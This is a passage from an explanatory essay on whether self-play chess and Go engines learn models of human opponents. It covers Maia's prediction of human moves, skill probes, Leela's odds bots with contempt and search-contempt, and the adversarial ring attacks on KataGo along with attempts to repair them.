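It is less certain that the look-ahead inside the network uses the same *p* for the opponent's replies. The design doesn't require this in a single pass through the network, but training strongly encourages it, because the network learns to predict the results of a search that uses *p* this way, from games in which a Leela network made every reply. The puzzle experiments cannot confirm it. When a reply is obvious, Leela and an ordinary club player would both make it, so a probe that detects the reply doesn't show which player's replies the network is predicting. A better test would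 use positions in which club players usually reply one way and Leela another, and check which reply the probe can read.

If Leela models its opponent as a copy of itself, all its predictions about people come from what it has learned about chess. Those predictions will be right whenever a person plays as Leela would. Researchers have measured how often that happens, though for a different purpose.

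### Maia and the match with human moves

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, wanted an engine that plays like a person of a given strength. They took Leela's framework and replaced its self-play games with human games from Lichess. They trained nine networks, called Maia, to predict the human player's move. There is one network for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, and each trained on 12 million games, which is enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman play.

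For the test, they drew another 10,000 games from each rating band. They left out the first ten half-moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and any moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. This left about 500,000 positions per band. An engine's score was the share of positions in which it chose the same move as the person.

The versions of Leela matched at best between 26% and 46% of the human players' moves, and Stockfish between 35% and 41%, depending on how far ahead it could search. Every Maia network matched over 50% on at least one rating band. The highest score was 52.9%, by the network trained on 1900-rated players when tested on players of that rating. Each Maia network did best on players close to its own training band. Leela's scores showed no such peak, and one version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

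Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *Maia-2* with stronger players included. Their own network, also called Maia-2, covers all levels at once and takes both players' ratings as input.

| Players' rating | Stockfish | Leela | Maia 1100 | Maia 1900 | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 36.9% | 40.0% | 51.5% | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| 1600–2000 | 39.8% | 44.3% | 49.1% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
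| Over 2000 | 44.6% | 47.8% | 45.9% | 53.2% | 53.9% |

The figures for Stockfish and Leela are for the strongest version of each in the test. No program could come close to 100%, because people with the same rating play different moves in the same position, and one person may play differently on different days. Maia-3, the newest network in the series, matches 57.1% of moves on another set of games, where Maia-2 matches 52.0%.

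Maia is an imperfect twin because it chooses its move without a search, whereas Leela searches, as engines normally do. McIlroy-Young and colleagues left search out because they found that even a very small one lowered Maia's score by 5 to 10 percentage points. Some of Leela's deficit may therefore come from searching instead of from the lack of human data.

### How much of the agreement comes from good moves

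Leela trained without human games, yet it correctly predicts 77% as many human moves as Maia-2 for the weakest group of players in the table and 89% as many for the strongest. Tang and colleagues' explanation is that engines match people only where good play and human play happen to coincide, and several of the measurements support this.

Leela agrees with people no more often than it agrees with another engine. On McIlroy-Young and colleagues' test positions, the strongest Leela and the strongest Stockfish chose the same move 47% of the time, while Leela's highest rate of agreement with human players was 46%. Agreement at this level does not show that Leela has a model of the other player, whether human or engine.

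Leela also agrees more often with stronger players. Its agreement is about eight points higher for players rated over 2000 than for those rated up to 1600, as expected if the overlap consists of good moves. All the engines match the person's move more often when the position has one clearly best move, which is often something obvious such as recapturing a piece, and less often when the person makes a mistake.

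Maia's lead over Leela in predicting human moves shrinks as players get stronger. Maia-2 is about 12 points ahead for players rated up to 1600 but only 6 points ahead for players over 2000. This is the expected pattern if Maia's lead comes from what it learned about human play in particular, because weaker players play least like an engine. In Go, the human-trained network that DeepMind compared with AlphaGo Zero was 5.3 points better at predicting professionals' moves, close to Maia-2's lead for strong chess players. Maia is also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes. According to Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* (2020), Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time, even when a player leaves the queen to be captured for free.

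However, the strongest Leela chose the same move as Maia 1900 in 63% of positions, far more often than it agreed with Stockfish. This is partly because Maia predicts the most typical human move, which is easier to match than one individual's move. But that should help Stockfish too, and its agreement rises only from 41% with 1900-rated players to 46% with Maia 1900, while Leela's rises from 46% to 63%. Leela and Maia have the same basic network design, which may lead them to similar choices when several moves are good. That similarity would not require Leela to have any information about people.

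Evidence that Leela matches human moves better as it gets stronger is mixed. In McIlroy-Young and colleagues' test, scores rose steadily from the weakest version to the strongest. In Tang and colleagues' test, versions labelled 1500, 2200 and 3200 all scored about 44% on average. The labels come from Leela's internal rating system and may refer to different networks in the two papers.

Most of Leela's agreement with people therefore comes from good moves, and some of the rest may come from the network's design. Leela uses the same network to propose its own moves and to predict its opponent's replies, so its score also roughly measures how well its opponent model fits human opponents. Its preferred move differs from the person's more than half the time, and it matches the moves of weak players least often, whose mistakes would be the easiest to exploit.

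### Networks that encode a player's skill

Estimating how strong the players are can help a network learn to predict human games, because a strong player and a weak one will continue differently from the same position. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tested whether Chess-GPT makes such estimates. Chess-GPT is a small language model that learned to predict the next character in written records of chess games, which included the moves but no ratings.

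Karvonen first trained a probe to estimate White's rating from the model's activations between turns 25 and 35. The results were hard to interpret because most players in the data have similar ratings, and even a probe on a model with random weights was off by only 215 points on average. Karvonen therefore switched to the easier task of classifying players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. On this task, the probe did significantly better on the trained model than on the random one. Karvonen also reports that the estimate of skill influences which move the model selects.

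Chess-GPT thus learned part of a model of humans, although this was not an explicit training goal. It learned to estimate the players' strength because doing so helped it predict their moves.

Maia-2 and Maia-3, by contrast, receive the ratings as input, so experiments on them cannot show that a network infers skill, but they do show how it uses the ratings. Tang and colleagues found that changing the rating of the player to move can alter up to 22% of Maia-2's predicted moves, while changing the opponent's rating alters at most 6%. It seems that people choose moves mostly based on the position and adjust slightly to their opponent, and Maia-2 has learned this pattern.

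In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested whether Maia-2 has less chess knowledge at a low rating or uses the same knowledge differently. They collected over a million positions in which the network blunders at the lowest setting but finds the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96% accurate at every setting. When the researchers retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, to choose the best move, the share of best moves at the lowest settings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Even at a low rating, Maia-2 represents threats that it predicts a beginner will miss.

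In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) switched off each of Maia-3's attention heads in turn at ratings from 700 to 2500. The heads that mattered most for forks were on average 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper in the eight-layer network at the highest rating than at the lowest. The rating therefore changes how the network calculates its move as well as which move it chooses.

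In these networks, a model of human players appears to be an addition to ordinary chess knowledge. Leela already has that knowledge, and a similar network can clearly represent the addition, but Leela's training doesn't reward learning it. Both sides in a self-play game have the same strength, so estimating the opponent's skill would not improve Leela's predictions. The training adds some randomness to the moves, which produces occasional bad ones, but these don't help predict how well the same player will play later.

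### A skill probe for a self-play network

This argument is based on what training rewards, and a direct test would be better. No published study appears to have looked for an estimate of the players' skill inside a self-play network. McGrath and colleagues did not include skill in the library of concepts they used on AlphaZero, and the look-ahead studies of Leela concern moves rather than skill.

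The experiment would start from Karvonen's. Researchers would take positions from human games in which the opponent is rated either below 1550 or above 2050, and run them through a Leela network that still receives the last eight positions. They would train a probe on the network's activations to tell the two groups apart, then test it on games by other players. The groups should have similar material and evaluations, because otherwise the probe might succeed just by detecting who is winning.

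Three comparisons would make the result easier to interpret:

- the same probe on the raw input and on a copy of Leela with random weights, because positions from weak games look different even to an untrained network;
- the same probe on a network of Leela's design trained on human games of all levels, without the ratings, to confirm that the method can find an estimate of skill where one should exist;
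- the same probe on Leela with only the current position as input, to find out how much depends on the recent moves.

The Maia networks would not suit the second comparison, because each of the originals was trained on games by players in only one narrow rating band, and Maia-2 and Maia-3 receive the players' ratings as input.

If the probe did no better on Leela than on the random copy, but succeeded on the human-trained network, that would be good evidence that self-play had not produced an estimate of skill. A success on Leela would be harder to interpret. Leela evaluates positions and receives the last eight as input, so it could also detect that the opponent has just made a bad move. A probe could turn that into a decent guess at the opponent's rating, even if Leela never uses the bad move to predict what the opponent will do next.

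Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by shifting Leela's activations in the direction that the probe associates with weak players. They would then check whether Leela's predicted reply changes from the best move to one that Maia-3 predicts for a weak player, and whether Leela sets traps more often. If neither happens, Leela encodes information about the quality of recent play but doesn't use it as a model of a person. If both happen, self-play has produced something much closer to a human model than the argument from training suggests.

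A simpler version needs no probe. Researchers could keep the current position fixed, change only the history so that the position follows either sound play or a series of blunders, and compare the moves that Leela chooses. When Jenner and colleagues altered the history before retraining their network, Leela's output usually stayed much the same, but in some positions it changed a great deal, for reasons they could not identify. Nobody has checked whether those changes are related to the strength of the earlier moves. The experiment would take few resources, since the networks and the games are public, and Cruz ran all of the look-ahead experiments in two days on one consumer graphics card.

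## Leela odds bots and the return of a human model

In a game at odds, the stronger player starts without a piece, such as a knight or the queen. Since 2023, volunteers have run versions of Leela on Lichess that give odds to human challengers. These bots had played a million games by December 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The developers started from an engine that had learned without human data and improved its play at odds by adding assumptions about its opponents, first through a setting and then through training.

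### Why a lost position gives the engine little guidance

Equilibrium play guarantees the value of the game, which should be a loss for a player who starts a knight down. Every legal move achieves that value, so by this standard all moves are equally good, including one that gives away the queen.

Leela's estimates are imperfect, so it still rates some moves above others, but its ratings assume an opponent as strong as Leela. Suppose one move leads to a simple endgame that such an opponent would win 97% of the time and otherwise draw, and another starts a messy attack that the opponent would beat 98% of the time. Leela chooses the endgame, although a good human player would probably win it too and might well go wrong against the attack.

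Leela sets no traps because it calculates as if the opponent will avoid them. This matters little in an ordinary game against a person, which Leela will almost certainly win anyway. When Leela starts a piece down, it can recover only if the opponent makes mistakes, but it doesn't steer toward positions where people make them because its calculations assume there will be none.

### Contempt: one number for the opponent

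Chess programmers have long used "contempt" for a setting that changes the score of a draw. As Chessprogramming wiki's *Contempt Factor* explains, an engine that is assumed to be stronger than its opponent can score a draw as slightly bad, which makes it play on. Leela's version, introduced in 2023 in Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, adjusts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss to fit an assumed rating gap between the players. Leela's value head predicts these three chances separately, and its overall estimate is the chance of a win, *W*, minus the chance of a loss, *L*.

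The calculation treats the result as a random quantity with average μ and spread *s*. Leela wins if the quantity exceeds 1, loses if it falls below −1 and draws otherwise:

$$W = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1-\mu)/s}}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1+\mu)/s}}, \qquad s = \frac{2}{\ln(1/W-1)+\ln(1/L-1)}$$

A large *s* means a sharp position, in which either side could easily go wrong. ChessEngineLab, a chess blog, got the square of *s* from a Leela developer as the formula behind contempt. Ajedrecista, in *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*, a forum post, showed that this square shrinks as a position becomes more drawish. Contempt multiplies it by Δ, a number that grows with the assumed rating gap, and adds the product to the average:

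$$\mu' = \mu + s^2\Delta$$

The stronger player's prospects therefore improve most in sharp positions. In an example with invented numbers, Leela is a knight down and can exchange queens or keep them and attack. Setting Δ to 1 changes its estimates as follows.

| | Win | Loss | Estimate (*W* − *L*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, no contempt | 1% | 70% | −0.69 |
| Attack, no contempt | 5% | 75% | −0.70 |
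| Exchange, with contempt | 1.7% | 57.8% | −0.56 |
| Attack, with contempt | 13.5% | 50.4% | −0.37 |

Without contempt, the exchange is marginally better. Contempt raises μ by 0.28 for the exchange and 1.17 for the attack, because *s* is 0.53 after the exchange and 1.08 after the attack. This makes the attack clearly better. The full setting also adjusts *s* to the players' assumed accuracy, which the example leaves out.

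Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* reports that the first knight-odds bot assumed a rating of 2800 for the human and 3300 for Leela. Few people are rated 2800, so this setting did not describe the typical challenger. The developers chose the settings with help from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster with long experience of odds games, and later found that the best contempt values for larger handicaps were much the same. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* takes this to mean that contempt mainly produced reasonable openings and avoided forced exchanges. The assumed rating gap therefore partly controlled Leela's style of play.

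Its scale did not come from human chess either, since the original version used a rating model designed for games between top engines. According to Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024), users had to enter 2750 and 2550 to simulate a 2700-rated player against a 2300-rated one. The next release corrected this.

Contempt also does not change the policy head or weaken the search, which still finds tactics far beyond the assumed opponent's ability. It lowers the opponent's expected score without predicting any particular mistake. It is a human model only in a loose sense, because it assumes a strength for the opponent but includes nothing about how people play.

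Even so, it changes Leela's moves a great deal. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler used it to find openings against weaker opponents. He writes that when other engines take over the positions it recommends, they head for a worse but defensible endgame. The best move against an engine can therefore be very different from the most useful move against a person. Sadler adds that wild play is not always right against a weaker opponent, because the right approach depends on what each player is good at, which a rating gap doesn't show.

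The knight-odds bot already did well against strong players with contempt and an ordinary network. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated the bot's level after three months at about 2630 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, in games of at least 5+5 (five minutes per player plus five seconds per move). At 1+1, the bot won 178 games against strong players, drew two and lost none.

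### Networks trained against imitations of people

In 2024, the developers began to train networks for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the first. Leela played knight-odds games, with contempt switched on, against an engine that imitated strong human players, and the developers then fine-tuned a strong existing Leela network by continuing its training on these games. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, reports that each of the various networks was trained on 100,000 to 500,000 games, whereas training from scratch would take millions. The opponents at first included Maia, the human-trained version of Leela.

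The two sides never swap colours in these games. Kolby Mcgowan, who works on the bots with Kaufman, explains that the network therefore learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other, so its search can look for moves that people are likely to miss. When Leela considers its opponent's reply, the policy head suggests the moves a human-like player tends to make, instead of the moves Leela would make. A bot that gives odds as Black has to swap the colours before it queries the network, because the stronger player was always White in training.

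The value head presumably changes too. It learns from games that a human-like player lost after starting a piece up, so positions in which such players go wrong should get better estimates. The developers reported that with the new network they no longer needed contempt to account for a position's difficulty, and that Leela needed less search to find reasonable moves.

All the games in this training are between programs, but one of the programs learned from people. The training is no longer human-free, because information about human mistakes enters indirectly through that program. A rule that only excluded human games from the final training set would still have allowed this.

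The resulting human model describes typical players. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of the bots' games on Lichess, notes that Leela could in principle study an individual's past games to predict their mistakes, but doesn't. A commenter adds that, as far as they know, Maia has no information about the time control, although people blunder more when they have less time.

### Results against people

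The clearest before-and-after comparison involves two grandmasters with almost identical ratings, David Navara and Awonder Liang. Navara played the contempt version at knight odds in March 2024, and Liang played an odds network in December. In the 3+2 games, Leela scored 1.5 points out of 6 against Navara and 8 out of 10 against Liang, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). The difference corresponds to a gain of about 430 Elo points, although 16 games are far too few for a precise estimate.

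| Opponent | Handicap | Time control | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 (contempt only) | Knight | Mixed, fast | 3–7 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Mixed, fast | 9.5–4.5 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
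| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen for knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Lenderman in an unofficial match. The best earlier result Marcogio9 cites is from Komodo Dragon, a conventional engine, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 over three knight-odds matches with grandmasters. Nakamura, one of the world's top players, had lost 14–2 at knight odds before playing the rook-odds bot. According to Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, he expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

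People do much better with more time. All of Leela's wins against Liang came at 3+2, and in the four longer games it drew three and lost one. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes Kaufman's account of how Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, won his first two games at 60+30, lost one and drew the other five. After the first day, the developers raised Leela's limit from 20,000 to 30,000 nodes (positions in the search) per move. Leela won the rest of the match 3–2, though Kaufman says this may be a coincidence. Even with the higher limit, it typically took about 1.5 seconds per move.

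The Jerusalem event is probably the best evidence from slow games, because it had prize money and anti-cheating measures. At rook odds, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166, for a performance rating of 2321. Everyone who beat it had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, while some players lost with 90–92%. Most of Leela's wins came from complicated tactics that masters can usually see if they have enough time. In blitz at 3+2, the same bot had reached a performance rating of 2909 at rook odds against players in the world's top 50. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the extra time was worth about 600 rating points to people, compared with about 500 in ordinary chess.

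The usual Lichess statistics are less reliable. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that they overstate the bot's strength, because players who start winning move on to smaller handicaps or stop, and many people copy Leela's fast pace. Prize challenges give strong players a reason to continue, which reduces the first problem. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a blitz challenge in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. It offered $300 to the first titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours.

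The first games were played at 3+0 or an equivalent time limit, and Leela scored over 86% in some 300 of them. The organisers then allowed 3+1, and strong players played more than 400 further games. Only Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 in blitz, beat Leela overall, by 20–14. Felix Xie, an international master, came closest of the others, losing 25–32. Leela often played for closed positions, in which the human could find no way to win without giving material back. The games it lost averaged more than 70 moves.

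### What produced the improvement

The human model may not explain all of the rise from 3–7 against Navara to 9.5–4.5 against Liang, because the fine-tuning also changed the starting positions. Ordinary Leela networks had trained on games in which both sides began with all their pieces, and they misjudged positions with pieces missing. When Leela started without a bishop, the network seemed to "hallucinate" it back onto the board and overlooked the weak pawns that resulted. Training on handicap games against almost any opponent could have corrected such errors. Marcogio9 also mentions better openings as a main aim, and Kaufman's opening book takes account of results against people.

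The improvement extended beyond the handicap used in training. By November 2024, all the odds bots were using the network trained on knight-odds games, including the one that played without a queen. In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, Restrepo (2024), a regular opponent, discussed his results against the queen-odds bot. His score fell from about 60% to below half after what was apparently this update, a gain for the bot of perhaps 110–150 Elo points. The queen-for-knight bot of 2026 also used a network trained for a different handicap, rook odds. These results make it unlikely that the networks merely memorised one starting position, but they do not isolate the effect of the human model, because a network that had learned about missing pieces in general would also improve at other handicaps.

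A change to the search provides a better comparison. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) introduced a method that keeps the imagined opponent fallible. It searches Leela's own turns as usual. On the opponent's turns, it searches normally until it has visited the position a fixed number of times. After that, it picks replies in proportion to the visits each had received by that point, even if they turn out to be bad.

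The bait from the previous section is worth 0.8 to Leela if the opponent falls for it and −0.1 otherwise. In an example with a limit of ten visits, seven of the first ten visits go to the capture and three to the refusal. In an ordinary search, nearly all later visits soon go to the refusal because the capture loses, so the value of the bait falls towards −0.1. Search-contempt keeps the seven-to-three split, so the bait remains worth about 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.53.

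Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against the same opponent.

| Nodes searched per move | Games won, ordinary search | Games won, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, Leela won fewer games at 20,000 nodes than at 800. Joshi explains that the longer search makes it play more like a top engine in normal chess, which is a poor way to play without a queen. With search-contempt, more search kept helping. Since the handicap and the opponent stayed the same, the difference must come from how the search treated the opponent's replies. Joshi doesn't identify the opponent or give the number of games. He also reports that search-contempt gained the bots about 150 Elo points against people online.

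This is good evidence that expecting mistakes helps a great deal, but it does not show that the mistakes have to be typically human. The frozen replies come from a short search by Leela's own network. They reflect human habits if it is an odds network, which learned those habits in training, but an ordinary network's replies reflect what a weaker Leela would do.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that separates the effect of the human model from that of practice at odds against fallible opponents. Developers could run one by fine-tuning two copies of the same Leela network on equal numbers of knight-odds games. One copy would play against a human-like network, and the other against an ordinary Leela with its search reduced until it was equally strong. Both copies would learn about missing pieces and fallible opponents, but only the first would learn about human mistakes. If the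 first then did better against people, with both using the same search and opening book, the advantage would come from the human model. The ordinary Leela would have to be weakened because at full strength it would win nearly every game, leaving the network little to learn from the results.

### Exploiting mistakes without human data

Joshi also ran search-contempt in normal chess, with Leela playing against itself. In one balanced position, ordinary search chose a quiet rook move that kept the estimate at 0, while search-contempt pushed a pawn. Leela's network initially rated the position after the pawn move as even, but a longer search put it at −0.82, close to lost. The move would succeed only against an opponent who searched no further than the first few visits. A self-play engine can set traps without any data about people, once a designer has it treat the opponent as a weaker copy of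 itself.

This weakens the protection Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to get by withholding human data. A model of people's typical mistakes would make them easier to manipulate, but Leela became dangerous at knight odds when given only an assumed rating for its opponent. How much protection remains depends on how closely people's mistakes resemble those of a weakened engine. The evidence from Maia suggests the resemblance is limited, since weaker versions of Leela predicted human moves no better than stronger ones, and did worse in one test.

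The odds bots' model of people is also still crude. Leela plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given handicap, so it often allows an early draw by repetition when the human has come out of the opening well. In Jerusalem, stronger players tended to decline these draws, while weaker players accepted them. Leela's performance rating was 2417 against the nine titled players, nearly 100 points higher than against the whole field. A bot that estimated each opponent's strength could use that estimate to decide when to avoid the repetition.

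## KataGo and the positions self-play never taught it

People have beaten superhuman Go engines by exploiting a mistake that hardly any human player would make. Researchers found this weakness in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine.

### KataGo's human inputs

David Wu created KataGo at the trading firm Jane Street to reduce the computation AlphaZero's method needs. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo started from random play, used no outside data and overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics cards. This took about a fiftieth of the computation used for ELF OpenGo.

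One of Wu's changes was to train the policy head to predict the opponent's reply as well as KataGo's own move. This explicit opponent model speeds up training, but KataGo never uses it to choose a move, and the opponent it predicts is another copy of KataGo.

Wu also gave the network some information that AlphaGo Zero had to learn. The input marks stones that a ladder would capture and areas that are safe even if their owner passes every turn. It also marks any group with three or fewer liberties, the empty points next to a group that an opponent must fill to capture it. Without these features and two small optimisations for the end of the game, a test run needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength.

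The original KataGo still counts as human-free because the features describe Go rather than people. Its later networks are harder to classify. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that 14% of the self-play games in KataGo's main training run start from custom positions that rarely come up in self-play. These positions improve its analysis of human games and its handling of the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening.

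Some side projects went further. *Experimental Neural Nets*, a KataGo release note, describes networks for which 5–10% of the starting positions or "hints" (good moves that the search must examine more closely) came from human games and other outside sources. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes training in which about 70% of the games started from a single hard Go problem, many from lines in earlier human solutions. KataGo still played every move it learned from, but people chose where some of the games began. When those positions came from human games, the training was not strictly human-free.

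### An adversary trained against one opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary started from random weights and learned much as AlphaZero does, with two differences. It played all its games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. If the adversary's move *a* leads to the position *s*ₐ, its search draws the reply *b* at random from KataGo's policy head:

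$$b \sim p_{\text{KataGo}}(b \mid s_a)$$

Unlike Leela in its ordinary form, the adversary therefore models a particular player other than itself.

The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The adversary first played early, weak checkpoints of KataGo that did not search. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers matched it against a later checkpoint or allowed KataGo more search.

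The first adversary won by inducing KataGo, playing without search, to end the game by passing while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The team then programmed KataGo not to pass so early and trained a second adversary, which won by capturing stones. Training the second adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. In the tests below, it used 600 simulations per move.

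| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy head only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations per move would take over an hour on a high-end home computer.

These results give a lower limit for KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, an equilibrium player would average at least 0. KataGo with 4,096 simulations averages 0.027 − 0.973, or −0.946, close to the worst possible score of −1. Self-play had made KataGo superhuman, but its play was still far from equilibrium.

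The adversary is a poor Go player. It played over 2,300 games on the KGS server and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level, and a novice on the research team beat it. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and beginners can beat the adversary. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they give each player a single number. A high rating against ordinary opponents is little evidence of how badly an engine could do against an unusual one.

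A more accurate opponent model would have helped the adversary win more games. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at a million simulations. In five of those losses, it had reached a winning position but then made a losing move, because its search modeled KataGo as replying without searching. When the team had the adversary simulate KataGo's search as well, it found a winning move in all five positions, though one of them took 100,000 simulated visits.

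### Ring-shaped groups

The adversary starts by placing a small group of stones that looks dead (unable to escape capture). KataGo surrounds the group with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but plays elsewhere until it is too late.

In one game the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began the inner group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could still have rescued the ring until move 189, and Wang and colleagues think that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have seen how. In games like this, KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

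Wu hypothesizes that the network evaluates a group by passing information along its connected stones. In a ring, the information would return to its starting point without the network detecting the repetition, so the network would count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations in pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. The difference completed or broke a ring without affecting who was winning. A few groups of activations in layer 26 differed sharply within each pair, and later training on ring positions changed the same activations most. This fits Wu's hypothesis but does not prove it, because the team did not edit those activations to see whether KataGo's judgment improved.

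People can carry out the plan too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games, without a computer's help, against the strongest KataGo bot then available on KGS. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another self-play engine, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since used the plan against several more engines, including ELF OpenGo.

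### Attempted repairs

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions he had picked by hand from the adversary's games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against the new network at 1,600 simulations. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the network at 4,096 simulations, still by capturing rings.

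Wu added more positions, including some that online players had found, until the added positions made up a few tenths of a percent of the games. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against later networks. They also tried a more thorough repair of their own. For nine rounds, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the repaired KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

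| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 simulations | At 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no repair | 97% | – |
| May 2023, ring positions added | 47% | – |
| December 2023, more added | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024, more added | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 59% | 42% |

Each row shows the adversary trained against that network. The adversaries had different amounts of training, and Wang and colleagues stopped theirs early to meet a conference deadline. The rise from 47% to 75% therefore doesn't mean that the repairs made KataGo worse.

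The repairs worked well against attacks that KataGo had already faced. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the adversary that had beaten the December network to KataGo's training, and that adversary's win rate at 4,096 simulations fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary, which builds a larger, longer ring, and it won 75% of its games. Training this adversary, including its earlier versions, took 9% as much computation as training the KataGo network it beat.

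After nine rounds, the repaired network was harder to beat when it searched more. Two fresh adversaries won 81% and 91% of games against it at 512 simulations, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The adversary from the ninth round, which built on all the earlier ones, still won 42% at 65,536. The rings in these attacks differ mainly in size, location and the shape of the stones inside. Tseng and colleagues think that a person who knew how to beat one version would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

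They also found a weakness unrelated to rings, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations, though far fewer when KataGo searched more. The network misjudged the position even though its input marks the moves that this rule forbids. After Wu added examples to KataGo's training, the attack won none of 200 games.

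The latest network that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024. They did not test the stronger networks with a larger design that the KataGo project began releasing that month. The win rates therefore don't establish how vulnerable the networks of 2025 and 2026 are.

### Search, network or training

More search helps KataGo but does not remove the fault. Wang and colleagues tested ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 simulations, had made the losing move against an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 simulations, it found a winning move in eight of them. The finished adversary sets its traps further ahead. In five positions from games KataGo had lost to it with a million simulations, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion. The search relies on the value head's estimates, so if these are wrong until just before the capture, the search has to reach almost to the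 capture to detect the danger.

The network's design was a more plausible cause. All the engines known to have the weakness used convolutional networks, or probably did, and Tian and colleagues had already suspected that convolution caused problems with ladders. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post about the attack, suggested that convolution was the cause and that training on examples only moved the weakness around.

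Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a Go engine with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. It learned by self-play and reached the level of top professionals. An adversary adapted to it still won 78% of games at 65,536 simulations by capturing rings, and Pelrine found this engine the easiest of the new targets to beat. On an 11 × 11 board, the engine gave White a 79.9% chance of winning a ring position that Black should win. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

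The fault can therefore occur without convolution, though a much deeper transformer might avoid it. The transformer is also a purer case of human-free training than KataGo's main networks, because the team had no access to the custom starting positions and trained without them. This also left it weak against the Flying Dagger opening. Ryan Li, a professional, played the opening in one game, gained a large early lead and won. Li agreed to avoid it in the next game and lost. KataGo had the same weakness until Wu added positions from the opening to its training.

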